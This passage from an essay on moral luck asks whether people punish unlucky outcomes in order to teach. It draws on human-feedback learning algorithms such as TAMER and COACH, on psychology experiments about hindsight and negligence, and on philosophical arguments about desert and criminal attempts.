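TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, was an early attempt to do better. A person scores the agent's actions while it acts, and the agent learns to predict the scores and picks the action with the highest predicted score. It ignores later scores, so it has no reason to back up to get another good score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first systems that resemble the way developers now train language models on human judgments.

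TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same score whenever the agent takes it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that people don't score actions this way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In its first two attempts, a bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

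On the third attempt, every dog took the detour, so all the participants judged the same first step, on a scale from −50 to 50. They differed only in what they had seen the dog do before.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. The difference between the bad dog and each of the others is unlikely to be due to chance.

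MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the *advantage function*, which computer scientists already used for other purposes:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the learner would usually do in that situation.

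The child with the plates loses an average of 0.02 an evening by making two trips and 0.10 by walking with a tall stack. Suppose she would lose 0.20 by running with it. If she always runs, then walking with the tall stack has an advantage of −0.10 + 0.20 = +0.10, and her parents should praise her for it. If she always makes two trips, the same walk has an advantage of −0.10 + 0.02 = −0.08, and they should scold her. The praise leads her from running to walking, and once she makes two trips, the scolding keeps her from going back to carrying the tall stack.

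Praise based on the advantage also fades without undoing what the child has learned. If she makes two trips half the time and walks with the tall stack the other half, her average is −0.06, and making two trips deserves praise of 0.04. Once she makes two trips nine times in ten, her average is −0.028 and the praise shrinks to 0.008. A learner like TAMER would treat the shrinking praise as evidence that making two trips was getting worse. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case in which this made a robot unlearn correct behavior.

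The advantage function doesn't fit the dog experiment perfectly. For a dog that always takes the detour, the detour has an advantage of zero, but people gave the detour −18.3. The advantage function also predicts that people would be hardest on the good dog, because it had got worse, but they were no harder on it than on the alright dog. People may have been comparing the dog with how well they thought it should be doing by then, rather than with how well it usually did.

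The idea is also odd when applied to human punishment in general. It implies that a habitual offender deserves a lighter punishment than others for the same offence, because the offence is no worse than that person's usual conduct. Parents sometimes make such allowances, but courts usually punish habitual offenders more harshly.

### Letting feedback change the policy directly

MacGlashan and colleagues used the advantage function to build a learning method called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An actor-critic program has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH drops the second part and lets a person do its job. If $f$ is the person's feedback and $\alpha$ the learning rate, it changes the numbers $\theta$ that determine the policy by

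$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}.$$

The fraction equals $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a)$, so this is the policy-gradient rule for learners that adjust their action probabilities, with a person's feedback in place of the reward.

Feedback based on the advantage is clearer to such a learner than punishment alone. When the child is equally likely to use either method, average penalties push her 0.01 in the wrong direction, towards the tall stack, after an evening of two trips, and 0.05 towards two trips after an evening with the tall stack. If her parents use the advantage instead, they praise two trips by 0.04 and scold the tall stack by 0.04. Every evening then pushes her 0.02 towards two trips, which is also the average push from penalties alone.

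MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH reaches a policy that no small change would improve, provided that the feedback averages $Q$, or $Q$ minus any amount that doesn't depend on the action. Because only the average matters, each reward or punishment can depend partly on luck. Parents who punish every broken plate, and nothing else, meet this condition, although the child would learn slowly. If a parent could give the exact advantage, $Q - V$, the feedback would be policy-based and wouldn't depend on luck, because $Q$ and $V$ already average over everything that might happen.

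To do this, a teacher has to know how good the learner currently is, and people seem able to judge that. When Ho and colleagues asked participants to rate the virtual dog's ability after each day, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Participants were less accurate about how much it had improved since the day before, with a correlation of 0.44.

Timing is harder to handle because people take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, and the robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made about 30 decisions a second from noisy camera images. COACH therefore credits feedback to what the robot did a few steps earlier and spreads some of it over the actions before that. MacGlashan and colleagues taught the robot five behaviours this way. The right delay depends on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends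 COACH to neural networks, used a delay of just over a second, compared with 0.2 seconds in the original.

Spreading feedback over several actions means that an action sometimes gets the credit for a later one. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows why this does no lasting harm if the feedback equals the advantage. Averaged over the learner's own choices, the advantage is always zero:

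$$\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s) = 0.$$

Praise and scolding for later actions therefore cancel out in the long run, whatever the learner did earlier. Ordinary reward doesn't have this property.

Recent work keeps the idea that people judge by a moving standard. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) gives the same reason for modelling feedback as an advantage: teachers respond differently to a robot that is improving than to one that is merely doing as well as before. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) instead turns a person's running scores into comparisons between moments close together, so that the person's standard has had little time to change.

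However, *Pref-GUIDE* also cites an earlier system that did very well on difficult visual tasks by using people's live scores directly as reward. Treating feedback as reward can evidently work in some tasks, even if it fails badly when a learner can go round in circles. Bahrpeyma's survey covers many methods in which the rewards change during learning, and treats as unresolved how fast they can change without making the learner unstable.

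### What is left for punishing results

The research on messages supports the general claim that people punish to teach. It fits Sarin and Cushman's finding that people think a punishment for negligence has worked only if the culprit stops being negligent. But it weakens the explanation of moral luck, which requires a learner who does better when punishment depends on results.

Bad luck can badly mislead a child who looks for the message in a scolding. She thinks her parents are equally likely to want her to make two trips or to save time with the tall stack. She makes two trips, breaks a plate anyway, and a parent scolds her. If she takes the scolding as a comment on her method and believes such comments are right nine times in ten, her estimate of the chance that her parents want two trips falls from 50% to 10%.

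Now suppose she realises that her parent was in the next room and only heard the crash. He would have scolded her whichever method he preferred, so she learns nothing about the method from the scolding, and her estimate stays at 50%. She does learn that her parents care about plates. Since she already knows that tall stacks wobble, she can work out that she should avoid them. This takes her one evening, while a learner that only counts punishments would need months.

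A broken plate, like the spilled milk, can therefore be a good occasion for a message, but only while the child has something to learn. Once she knows that plates matter and how they break, scolding her for another accident gives her no new information. It might still make her more careful if she knows what to do but can't be bothered. In that case the scolding works as an incentive, as the theory of moral luck originally supposed.

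Both accounts can be true if punishment serves both purposes. Ho and colleagues say that the two strategies often coincide and that people may mix them. They point out that a scolding can mean "wrong" only because scoldings are already unpleasant; otherwise people could just as easily use biscuits to say no. An old urge to hurt those who cause harm could have come first, and the habit of reading meaning into punishment could have built on it.

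This division of labour does little to explain why the unlucky drunk driver is punished more. Both drivers already know that drunk driving kills people, so neither needs to be told. If either needs a message, it is surely the one who hit the tree, because he may think he got away with it. The one who killed a child has already had a far worse lesson than any court could give. Delivering a message also doesn't require years in prison. If the extra punishment for the unlucky driver teaches at all, it has to work as an incentive.

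The formal support for the theory also depends on learners responding to incentives. In the game between thieves and victims, stubborn punishment benefits victims because the thieves seek reward and stop stealing when it brings them too much punishment. A thief who tried to understand the victim's purpose might give up after one retaliation, or work out that the victim was bluffing.

Existing experiments can't easily settle the matter, because none of the main ones combines luck with a task of several steps. The dice games involve plenty of luck, but the roller makes only one choice, so a fine could be either an incentive or a message. The virtual dogs have several steps to learn but no luck, because a dog that steps towards the path always lands on it. Researchers could add wind to the garden, so that a dog that heads the right way sometimes ends up in the flowerbed. A teacher who is sending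 messages about the dog's choices, and who can see which way it was heading, should still reward it. If people scold it anyway, they are responding to where it ended up rather than to its choice.

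## What else could explain why bad luck raises blame?

The main alternative to the teaching theory is that people see the harm, conclude that the culprit must have been careless, and punish the carelessness rather than the bad luck. In other accounts, people do punish results, but for different reasons, such as a wish to even out losses or to end up on the same side as everyone else.

### Carelessness in hindsight

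People tend to think an event was more predictable once they know it happened. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. After a crash, the drive home looks more dangerous than it did beforehand, so the driver looks more negligent for setting off.

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery tested this explanation with a story much like Nagel's. Anna is giving her two-year-old son a bath when the phone rings. She tells him to stand near the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. When she comes back, he has drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him.

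In one experiment, 566 people each read about only one of the mothers. Those who read about Anna, whose child drowned, put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read about Beth. They also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely. But they didn't think Anna had known or believed any more about the danger than Beth had.

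On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave Anna an average punishment of 4.60 and Beth 3.15. A statistical analysis suggested that perceived risk and negligence accounted for part of this difference. Kneer and Machery found the same with a toymaker who doesn't test his paint for lead, although the supplier has had problems with lead before. There, risk and negligence accounted for almost all of the outcome's effect on wrongness and blame, but only some of its effect on punishment.

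This kind of analysis can't show which judgment came first. Kneer and Machery asked for the moral verdict before asking about risk, so some people may have wanted to punish Anna and then raised their risk estimate to justify punishing her. Kupfer et al. describe research in which people's view of a driver's character affected how reckless they thought the driver had been, even though the act and its outcome were the same.

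### The two mothers side by side

If people punish Anna more because they misjudge the risk, they should correct the mistake when they read about both mothers and see that only the result differs. Kneer and Machery therefore gave both bath stories to 95 people and both toymaker stories to another 320. The table shows how many of them gave the lucky and unlucky culprits the same ratings.

| Question | Bath | Toymaker |
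|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 89% | 89% |
| How blameworthy? | 87% | 83% |
| How permissible? | 96% | 90% |
| How much punishment? | 64% | 55% |

When people compare a lucky culprit with an unlucky one, most don't think the unlucky one is more blameworthy. Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck largely disappears, because philosophers had assumed that people would blame the unlucky culprit more even then. They compare judgments of a single case to misreading "The old man the boat", which seems ungrammatical until readers notice that "man" is the verb.

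The effect of luck on punishment is harder to explain away. Even after seeing both stories, more than a third of people gave the two mothers different punishments. The average effect of the drowning on punishment was still 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person), down from 0.79. Seeing both stories may make people want to look consistent, which would hide some of the effect of luck, but that wouldn't explain why they were so much less consistent about punishment than about blame.

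Kneer and Machery's results for blame conflict with Cushman's findings from the sculpture class story, where luck affected blame about as much as it affected punishment. The difference may come from the wording of the questions. Cushman asked how much blame someone deserved, while Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy the person was, and unpublished studies suggest that outcomes have more effect on answers to the first question. The teaching theory doesn't depend on how this is resolved, because it is mainly about punishment.

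### An expert fixes the risk

A stronger test is to change people's view of how risky an act was. Kneer and Skoczen did this in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* with a story about a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. She usually pays for flood protection, but this year she spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children.

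The flood raised punishment by 1.18 standard deviations and blame by 0.70. The increases were only 0.63 and 0.38 among other participants, who also read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. Hindsight therefore seems to cause a good part of the effect, rather than being only an excuse that people give afterwards.

About half of the effect on punishment remained, even though people who read about the flood no longer clearly thought Ms Russel was more negligent. With only 169 participants, the study could still have missed a small difference in perceived negligence. In a second story, a driver tests a repaired car by speeding through a junction on a usually deserted road. Holding the risk fixed in this story reduced the effect on punishment only from 1.45 to 1.12.

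Kneer and Skoczen also tried describing both possible endings before telling people which one had happened. This reduced the effect of the flood on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome made no clear difference.

Kneer and Skoczen don't think the remaining effect is entirely a mistake. They think the ordinary idea of punishment depends on outcomes, probably because punishment has practical purposes such as deterring and reforming offenders. This explanation is close to the teaching theory and has the same gap. Anyone who wanted to stop farmers from skipping flood protection would do better to punish every farmer who skipped it, including those whose rivers stayed low.

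### What readers fill in

In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) argue that many earlier researchers mistook an effect of suspected negligence for an effect of luck. Justin Martin also worked on the teaching theory with Cushman. The stories in these experiments seldom mention how careful the culprit was, so readers have to guess. When Jenny burns her partner's hand in the sculpture class, for example, they may think she should have asked her partner to wear welding gloves.

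The same problem affects comparisons between societies. In one story that Barrett and colleagues used, a man trips at a crowded party and bruises another guest's eye. People who judge him harshly may do so because they think he should have looked where he was going, not because they ignore his intentions.

Nobes and colleagues' own stories were about a man called Garmess, who comes home, hears noises upstairs and confronts a suspected intruder. In their first experiment, with 300 people, he kills either a burglar or a family friend, using either a gun or a baseball bat. Neither the victim nor the weapon had much effect, but people who thought Garmess more negligent judged him much more harshly.

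In the second experiment, with 241 people, Garmess was either armed or unarmed, and the intruder was either harmed or unharmed. Perceived negligence again mattered for every judgment, but the harm also had a strong effect of its own on punishment. People usually gave severe punishments only when Garmess seemed negligent and the intruder was harmed. This pattern roughly matches Nagel's product of fault and harm.

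Some judgments depend on neither negligence nor the harm itself. Martin and Cushman describe a study in which a cab driver refuses to take a couple, who later drown when a bridge collapses under their car. In one version, the driver had crossed the bridge safely, so the couple would have lived if he had taken them. In the other, he had driven off it himself, so they would have died anyway. People wanted him to pay more in damages in the first version, although he behaved the same way and the couple died in both. He could not have known that the bridge would fall, and he had the same lesson to learn about refusing passengers in both versions.

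### Blame for being wrong

An unlucky culprit has usually held a false belief as well as caused harm. Anna wrongly thought her son would stay by the tub, while Beth thought the same about hers and was right. In *Investigating the Neural and Cognitive Basis of Moral Luck*, Young, Nichols and Saxe (2010) separated the false belief from the harm by adding an "extra lucky" parent, Mitch, who tells his son to stay put and leaves the room. When he returns, the boy has climbed into the bath and is enjoying it.

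People blamed the extra lucky father more than a father whose son had stayed put, although neither boy was harmed. They did so even when the son had always obeyed before, which gave the father good reason to trust him. The father's being wrong about his son increased blame more than the harm did. This difference was clear in a group of 19 people, but in another group of 42 it could have been due to chance.

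Young and colleagues suggest that bad luck raises blame because a belief seems less justified once it turns out to be false. But this didn't explain all of the harm's effect, and their analysis suggested that people first blamed the father for the harm and then decided that his belief had been unreasonable. They also asked only about blame, and they acknowledge that outcomes usually affect punishment more than blame.

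Kneer and Machery doubt that false beliefs explain most cases of moral luck, because negligent people often haven't thought about the risk at all. But the extra lucky father is still a useful test of the teaching theory. He needs to learn that his son doesn't always stay put, and a scolding might help him remember it. If blame follows what a person needs to learn, people should blame him even though his son didn't drown.

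### Can the teaching theory accept all this?

Someone who wants to teach also needs to work out who has been careless. Suppose a parent in the next room thinks the child is equally likely to make two trips or carry the tall stack. If a plate breaks, the chance that she carried the tall stack rises from 50% to 83%, because tall stacks cause five times as many breakages. If nothing breaks, it falls only to 48%. Punishing the breakage is then a reasonable way to punish carelessness. The two theories are compatible, because the parent can infer the child's mistake from the breakage and punish it in order to teach her.

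The theories differ when the punisher already knows what the culprit did and how risky it was. Players in the dice games knew both and still punished unlucky rolls. Carelessness doesn't explain this, and teaching explains it only if the players were following a habit that is useful elsewhere.

Defenders of the carelessness account can also appeal to habit. Because culprits may lie about how careful they were, a strong tendency to treat harm as a sign of fault would be useful. It might persist even when people know how careful the culprit was, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them.

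The carelessness account less easily explains why bad luck affects punishment more than partner choice. A careless person is a bad partner, so if causing harm makes someone seem careless, others should avoid that person as well as punish them. But most players ignored unlucky rolls when they decided whether to switch partners, and children had no clear preference about inviting a boy who had caused an accident.

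These tests are not ideal, though, because nobody can roll a die carelessly, and a child who breaks a mirror may still be good at hockey. Many parents would probably hesitate to hire Anna as a babysitter, even if they would have hired Beth. A better experiment would tell people the true risk of a flood and ask both how much to punish Ms Russel and whether they would work for her. If the flood affected only punishment, carelessness alone could not explain the effect. If it affected both answers equally, the teaching theory would lose its best evidence.

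### Evening out the money

Some punishers may dislike having less than the culprit. This would explain about half the effect of a bad roll in the first dice game, where players took money even from rollers who had no choice.

It could also explain why players fined unlucky partners but didn't leave them. In the $4 game, a $2 fine halves the roller's lead after a selfish split, but switching partners doesn't change that lead.

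A wish for equal payoffs doesn't explain why the penalty for a bad roll was about twice as large when the roller had a choice of dice, or why people who read about Anna want to punish her, since they have lost nothing themselves. To separate this motive from a wish to teach, experimenters could use a game in which both players lose the same amount on a bad roll. A player who only wanted equality would have no inequality to correct, but one who wanted to teach would still have a reason to discourage the riskier die.

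### Taking the same side

*A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013) offers an explanation of moral judgment that doesn't depend on improving anyone's behaviour. Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban consider people who watch a quarrel and must choose a side. If they split evenly, they may end up fighting one another. They could all support the stronger person, but then strong people could exploit everyone else. If they each support their own friends, small squabbles could grow into feuds. If they all oppose whoever did something wrong, they can stay on the same side without always favouring the same people.

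Bystanders often get involved. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of morality*, cite American crime figures from the 1990s in which other people were present at 72% of assaults, and roughly half became involved.

The best evidence for this theory is that people condemn many acts that do no harm, and some that do good. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five, which is strange if moral judgment is meant to prevent harm. A common explanation is that people follow rough rules that usually prevent harm but sometimes lead to mistakes. DeScioli (2016), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, thinks the mistakes are too large and too systematic for this explanation to work. In one experiment, people were more willing to kill a brother to save five brothers than to kill a stranger to save five strangers. If the rule against killing were a crude way of protecting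 people we care about, people should be least willing to break it by killing a brother. The same criticism applies to the teaching theory's explanation that fines for choosing the fair die result from a rough rule.

DeScioli doesn't discuss accidents, and his theory could apply to them in two ways. Harm might be a good signal for choosing sides, because bystanders can agree more easily that a child is dead than on how carefully someone was driving. But DeScioli thinks bystanders judge actions, and a drunk driver who kills a child can have done the same thing as one who harms no one. This second reading fits judgments of wrongness, which mostly ignore luck, better than it fits punishment.

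The theory also suggests that people should punish accidents more when others know about them, whereas a teacher would have the same reason to punish either way. Players in the dice games punished unlucky rolls anonymously, with no group to side with, so taking sides can't be the whole explanation.

### Spite

Punishment may have started as a way to harm rivals. Biologists call an act spiteful if it harms someone else without directly benefiting the one who does it. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Rory Smead used a model of bargaining to show that spite can evolve when individuals direct it mainly at those who behave differently from themselves. The same conditions made fair offers more likely to evolve. The psychologist Nichola Raihani has argued that punishers can benefit from leaving a competitor worse off relative to themselves, even if the competitor's behavior never improves.

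Spite could lead to moral luck if accidents give people an excuse to attack their rivals. Someone who attacks a rival for no reason looks like a bully, but may get away with it if the rival has just accidentally broken a window. If so, we would expect people to punish a rival's accidents much more than a friend's, even when both could learn equally well from punishment.

The dice games give little evidence that players punished out of spite, since on average they rewarded generous rolls. Punishment could still have begun with spite and acquired other uses later.

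### When intention came to matter

Gibson (2026) considers why judgments of responsibility came to track intention. People might first have hit back at anyone who hurt them, and later learned to hold back when the harm was unintended. Holding back would be useful because someone who harms you by accident is less likely to do it again than someone who meant to. If so, explaining moral luck may not require a separate purpose for punishing accidents.

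Moral luck would then be what remains when people don't hold back completely. This fits well with the experiments Kupfer et al. describe, in which a second mental task made people judge accidents more harshly, and with Cushman's view that children gradually restrain their urge to punish accidents as they come to understand intention. Both are also compatible with the teaching explanation, unless people hold back equally with culprits who could learn and those who couldn't.

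### Where the accounts disagree

The clearest test would involve culprits who had control over what they did but can't learn. Suppose a careless driver hits a child in an avoidable crash, and the crash leaves the driver unable to form new memories, including memories of being punished. Experimenters could compare the punishments people choose for this driver and for one with an equally serious injury but a normal memory. The teaching theory predicts a lighter punishment for the driver who can't remember, while the carelessness account predicts no difference. A large difference is unlikely because people punish largely for retribution, and some might still punish the driver as a warning to others.

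The table gives each account's predictions. The predictions for taking sides, spite and an older habit of judging by results are inferences from how each is supposed to work.

| Account | Accident nobody could control | Lucky and unlucky culprits side by side | Choosing a partner | Culprit who cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Little punishment | Unlucky culprit gets more punishment, if punishing results is a habit | Luck hardly matters | Less punishment |
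| Inferred carelessness | Little punishment | Equal punishment, unless the inference persists like an illusion | Luck matters, because careless people are bad partners | Usual punishment for carelessness |
| Equal payoffs | Punishment if the culprit comes out ahead | More punishment for whoever comes out further ahead | Luck doesn't matter, because leaving doesn't close the gap | Usual punishment |
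| Taking sides | Little punishment, because nobody chose a wrong act | Equal punishment for the same act | Luck matters if others have turned against the culprit | Usual punishment |
| Spite | Punishment if the culprit is a rival | More punishment for the unlucky culprit, if harm provides an excuse | No clear prediction | Usual punishment |
| Older habit of judging by results | Some punishment | Smaller difference, because people have time to consider intention | Luck matters somewhat | Usual punishment |

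## Would a teaching role justify blaming people for bad luck?

Even if people punish accidents because punishment teaches, the driver who killed a child may deserve no more punishment than the driver who hit a tree. Explaining why people make a judgment doesn't show that the judgment is right. One question in a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare is whether morality is more like mathematics or language. Experiments on how people speak can reveal the rules of grammar, because usage partly determines those rules, but experiments on how people do sums would reveal their mistakes rather than the truths of arithmetic. If morality is like mathematics, Cushman's experiments tell us little about what the unlucky driver deserves.

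The handout also points out that the question of how much blame someone deserves is ambiguous. It may be about what that person did, or about whether other people would be right to blame them. Someone could think the two drivers acted equally badly and still think a court should punish one of them more.

### An argument from usefulness

The philosopher Victor Kumar presents moral luck as a clash between intuitive reactions to cases and an abstract principle of responsibility. In *Empirical Vindication of Moral Luck* (2019), Kumar defends the intuitive reactions. To get such a defence from the teaching theory, we need a moral premise as well as evidence about learning:

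1. A way of blaming people is justified if it does more good than the alternatives, counting the harm to the people who get the blame.
2. Blaming careless people more when they cause harm makes people more careful.
3. It does more good than the alternatives, such as blaming everyone equally for the same carelessness.
4. People are therefore right to blame the unlucky more.

Blaming people for harm plausibly makes them more careful, but it is much harder to support the claim that it does so better than other kinds of blame. Nobody seems to have compared them directly, and both the plates example and Brownback and Kuhn's experiment suggest that punishing carelessness itself works better when the punisher can see it.

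Better evidence could settle these doubts, but it couldn't settle whether usefulness is enough to justify blame.

### Blame as a way of changing people

Some philosophers think that responsibility depends on what blame can achieve. Moritz Schlick, in *Problems of Ethics* (1930), treated punishment as a means of education. He held that the responsible person is the one whose motives we have to change to prevent similar acts. J. J. C. Smart illustrated a similar view in 1961 with the example of schoolboys who don't do their homework. Threatening a lazy boy may get him to do the work, but threatening a boy who can't understand the work is useless.

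The standard objection is that deserving blame is different from being improved by it. Scolding can improve a puppy, although puppies don't deserve blame, and a man who confesses to murder on his deathbed deserves blame even though it will never improve him.

On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik discusses a harder case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Agnes has always done as much good as she could, and nothing she did has hurt anyone. Punishing her as a scapegoat might still do more good than leaving her alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that she has done something wrong. Tomasik accepts that "wrong" doesn't ordinarily mean "useful to punish", but he is interested only in what it is useful to do. His position is consistent, but it doesn't answer the original question, because it could show that we should treat the unlucky driver as more blameworthy without showing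 that he is more blameworthy.

Manuel Vargas offers a less direct version in *Building Better Beings* (2013). Vargas justifies the practice of praise and blame as a whole, on the grounds that it helps people get better at recognising moral reasons and acting on them. Whether a particular person deserves blame then depends on the rules of the practice rather than on whether blaming that person will help, so the dying murderer is still blameworthy and Agnes is not. On this view, moral luck would be justified if rules that count results produced better people than rules that ignore them.

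The unlucky driver could still complain that he is serving extra years to teach other people. Anyone who thinks punishment should never exceed what a person deserves will take this complaint seriously, however well the practice works.

The complaint fails if causing harm makes a person deserve more blame. Berman (2021), in *Blameworthiness, Desert, and Luck*, argues that results affect how severely someone deserves to be blamed, but not whether they are liable to blame. However, the driver would then deserve the extra blame even if it taught nobody anything, so desert would justify it rather than the teaching theory.

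### Can we trust the feeling that he deserves more?

Many people feel that the unlucky driver deserves more punishment, and philosophers often treat such feelings as evidence that the driver does. Wiegman (2017) argues in *The Evolution of Retribution* that an evolutionary explanation of retributive feelings undermines this evidence.

Wiegman uses an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter to illustrate how anger could have evolved. Groups of four strangers received 20 units each and could contribute some or all of them to a common project. Each unit contributed gave every member 0.4 units, so someone who contributed nothing while the others contributed everything would finish with 44 units, and the others with 24. By the sixth round, 59% of players contributed nothing. In another version, players could give up one unit to punish someone by taking three units from them,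 and 39% contributed everything by the sixth round. Players punished just as often in the last round, when nobody could benefit from improved contributions. They also reported more anger at people who contributed much less than others. Anger may therefore lead people to punish without considering the benefits, even though the habit of punishing has benefits.

Wiegman then imagines that Geppetto builds a scrawny Pinocchio and expects bullies to pick on him. Fighting back will save Pinocchio trouble in the long run, but he may not foresee this when a bully is in front of him. Geppetto therefore gives him an urge to resist bullies whatever the immediate consequences, and Pinocchio comes to believe that resisting bullies is valuable in itself. Once he learns why he has the urge, he should stop treating it as evidence for that belief, because he would have the urge even if the belief were false,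 though he may still be wise to act on it.

If the teaching theory is right, people who feel that the unlucky driver deserves more are in Pinocchio's position. They would feel this whether or not he deserved more, as long as punishing accidents had been useful. A defender of moral luck therefore can't easily explain the feeling with the teaching theory and also treat it as evidence of what the driver deserves. Acting on the feeling may still do good, though Wiegman warns that natural selection doesn't guarantee this. Geppetto wanted to help Pinocchio, whereas selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce.

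Critics worry that similar arguments would undermine every moral belief, including the belief that pain is bad. Wiegman replies that his argument applies only to beliefs that an act has value apart from its consequences. The fact that punishment is useful can't be evidence that it has such value, but avoiding injury could be part of what makes a life go well.

The same argument may also undermine the feeling that equally careless drivers deserve equal punishment. People probably care about intentions partly because intentions predict how a partner will behave, so this feeling may also exist because it was useful. If evolution discredits both this feeling and the feeling that the unlucky driver deserves more punishment, neither is evidence of what the drivers deserve.

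### Judging acts by what people could expect

Someone who cares only about the effects of blame could still reject moral luck. Tomasik thinks we should usually judge acts by what people could reasonably have expected when they acted, because we want them to make good choices in future.

In Tomasik's example, Bob must choose between two medical procedures. One always causes 10 minutes of pain. The other causes no pain nine times in ten and 20 minutes otherwise, for an average of 2 minutes. Bob chooses the second, and the patient has 20 minutes of pain. We should still praise his choice, because we want him to make it again.

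Tomasik's essay applies the same reasoning to two drivers who run a red light, only one of whom hits a child. If hitting the child were purely a matter of chance, the drivers should get the same punishment. In practice, the driver who hit the child may have been more reckless, which would be a reason to punish that driver more. Punishing the harm also gives drivers a reason to look out for children. If the penalty were only for running the light, a driver who had decided to run it would gain nothing further by looking.

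This incentive is useful because the police can't see where a driver is looking. If they could, they could punish drivers for not looking, including those who hit nobody.

In *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, Tomasik (2013) adds that results are a better guide when people can try something many times and each failure does little damage. Mariko kills the fish her family catches so that they don't suffocate. One time in a hundred she misses the brain, and the fish may suffer more than if she had left it alone. If each success counts as 1, each failure as −1 and leaving a fish to suffocate as 0, killing it has an average value of 0.98.

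Praising Mariko for each success and blaming her for each failure would therefore usually teach her to continue. Suppose she learns at a rate of 0.3 and starts with the correct value. One failure lowers that value to about 0.39, which is still above zero, the value of doing nothing. A second failure in a row would bring it below zero, but she has a one in 10,000 chance of failing with both of the next two fish.

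Blame for bad results can't safely correct the kind of policy that led to the Cuban Missile Crisis, because waiting for enough bad results would be disastrous. Tomasik cites Noam Chomsky's view that the leaders who caused the crisis don't escape blame just because nuclear war didn't follow. Judging by results can also discourage people who did everything right but had bad luck, especially if they see someone careless succeed.

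### What the judge can see

Much of the case for blaming people for results depends on how little judges know about their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "epistemic argument" that results seem to matter in themselves only because they are evidence of what someone intended. For example, a would-be murderer who succeeds may have been more committed than one who fails. If we knew that both were equally committed, we would have no reason to treat them differently.

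On this view, results are a substitute for better evidence, so a judge who has better evidence should give them less weight. A broken plate is quite informative to a parent who often misreads how the child carries the plates. But if a parent who is right 99 times in 100 thinks the child made two trips, a breakage raises the chance that the child carried the tall stack from 1% to only about 5%.

Teaching can therefore justify blaming people for bad luck only in some cases. It can support a parent who was in the next room and punishes a child for a broken plate. It gives much less support to the verdict in the puzzle of the two drunk drivers, who by stipulation behaved identically, because we then can't use the crash to judge which of them was more careless.

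A defender could argue for a fixed rule of counting results, even when the judge seems to know enough to ignore them. Culprits lie, and judges may be too confident that they have seen through the lies. Such a rule could do more good overall than letting judges decide when to ignore results. But judges who followed it would knowingly treat some people worse for the sake of a reliable practice, and the unlucky driver could make the same complaint again.

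The epistemic argument leaves open whether to punish both drivers lightly or both severely. If we care about the risk they took, the punishment should reflect the harm that was likely when they set off. We would then punish the driver who got home more than people usually do for a harmless trip, and the driver who killed a child less than people usually do for a death.

### Attempts and completed crimes

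The law is a useful test of whether results should still count when intentions are known, because courts often know a good deal about what a defendant intended. In practice, results usually do affect punishment. In *Foreword*, Kadish writes that reducing punishment when the intended harm happens not to occur is a nearly universal doctrine of Western law, but has no rational support. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly asked why a criminal should be punished less because the harm failed to occur, when he may be just as dangerous and wicked.

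Sarch (2022), in *Don't Be Cruel*, gives the example of Bert and Ernie, who each shoot at someone, intending to kill. Ernie succeeds, but a pigeon flies into the path of Bert's bullet. In many places, Bert will get a lighter sentence. The Model Penal Code, which American lawyers drafted as a guide for state legislatures, instead gives most attempts the same grade as the completed crime. But it treats an attempt at a capital crime or a first-degree felony as a second-degree offence, so attempted murder is still a lesser crime than murder.

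If punishment is supposed to correct the offender, the Code's general rule makes sense. Bert needs correcting as much as Ernie does, and we learn nothing about his character from the pigeon. But a lighter sentence for attempts might sometimes save a life, because someone who has fired and missed has less to lose by firing again if he already faces a murderer's sentence.

Sarch defends lighter punishment for attempts without appealing to deterrence or teaching. Even if the law would be entitled to punish Bert as severely as Ernie, Sarch thinks legislators have a duty not to be cruel, and would breach it if they always imposed as much punishment as offenders' culpability allowed. Sparing people who happened to do no harm is one way, among others, to meet this duty. Ernie then gets no extra punishment for his bad luck, because the difference between the two punishments comes from reducing Bert's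 for his good luck.

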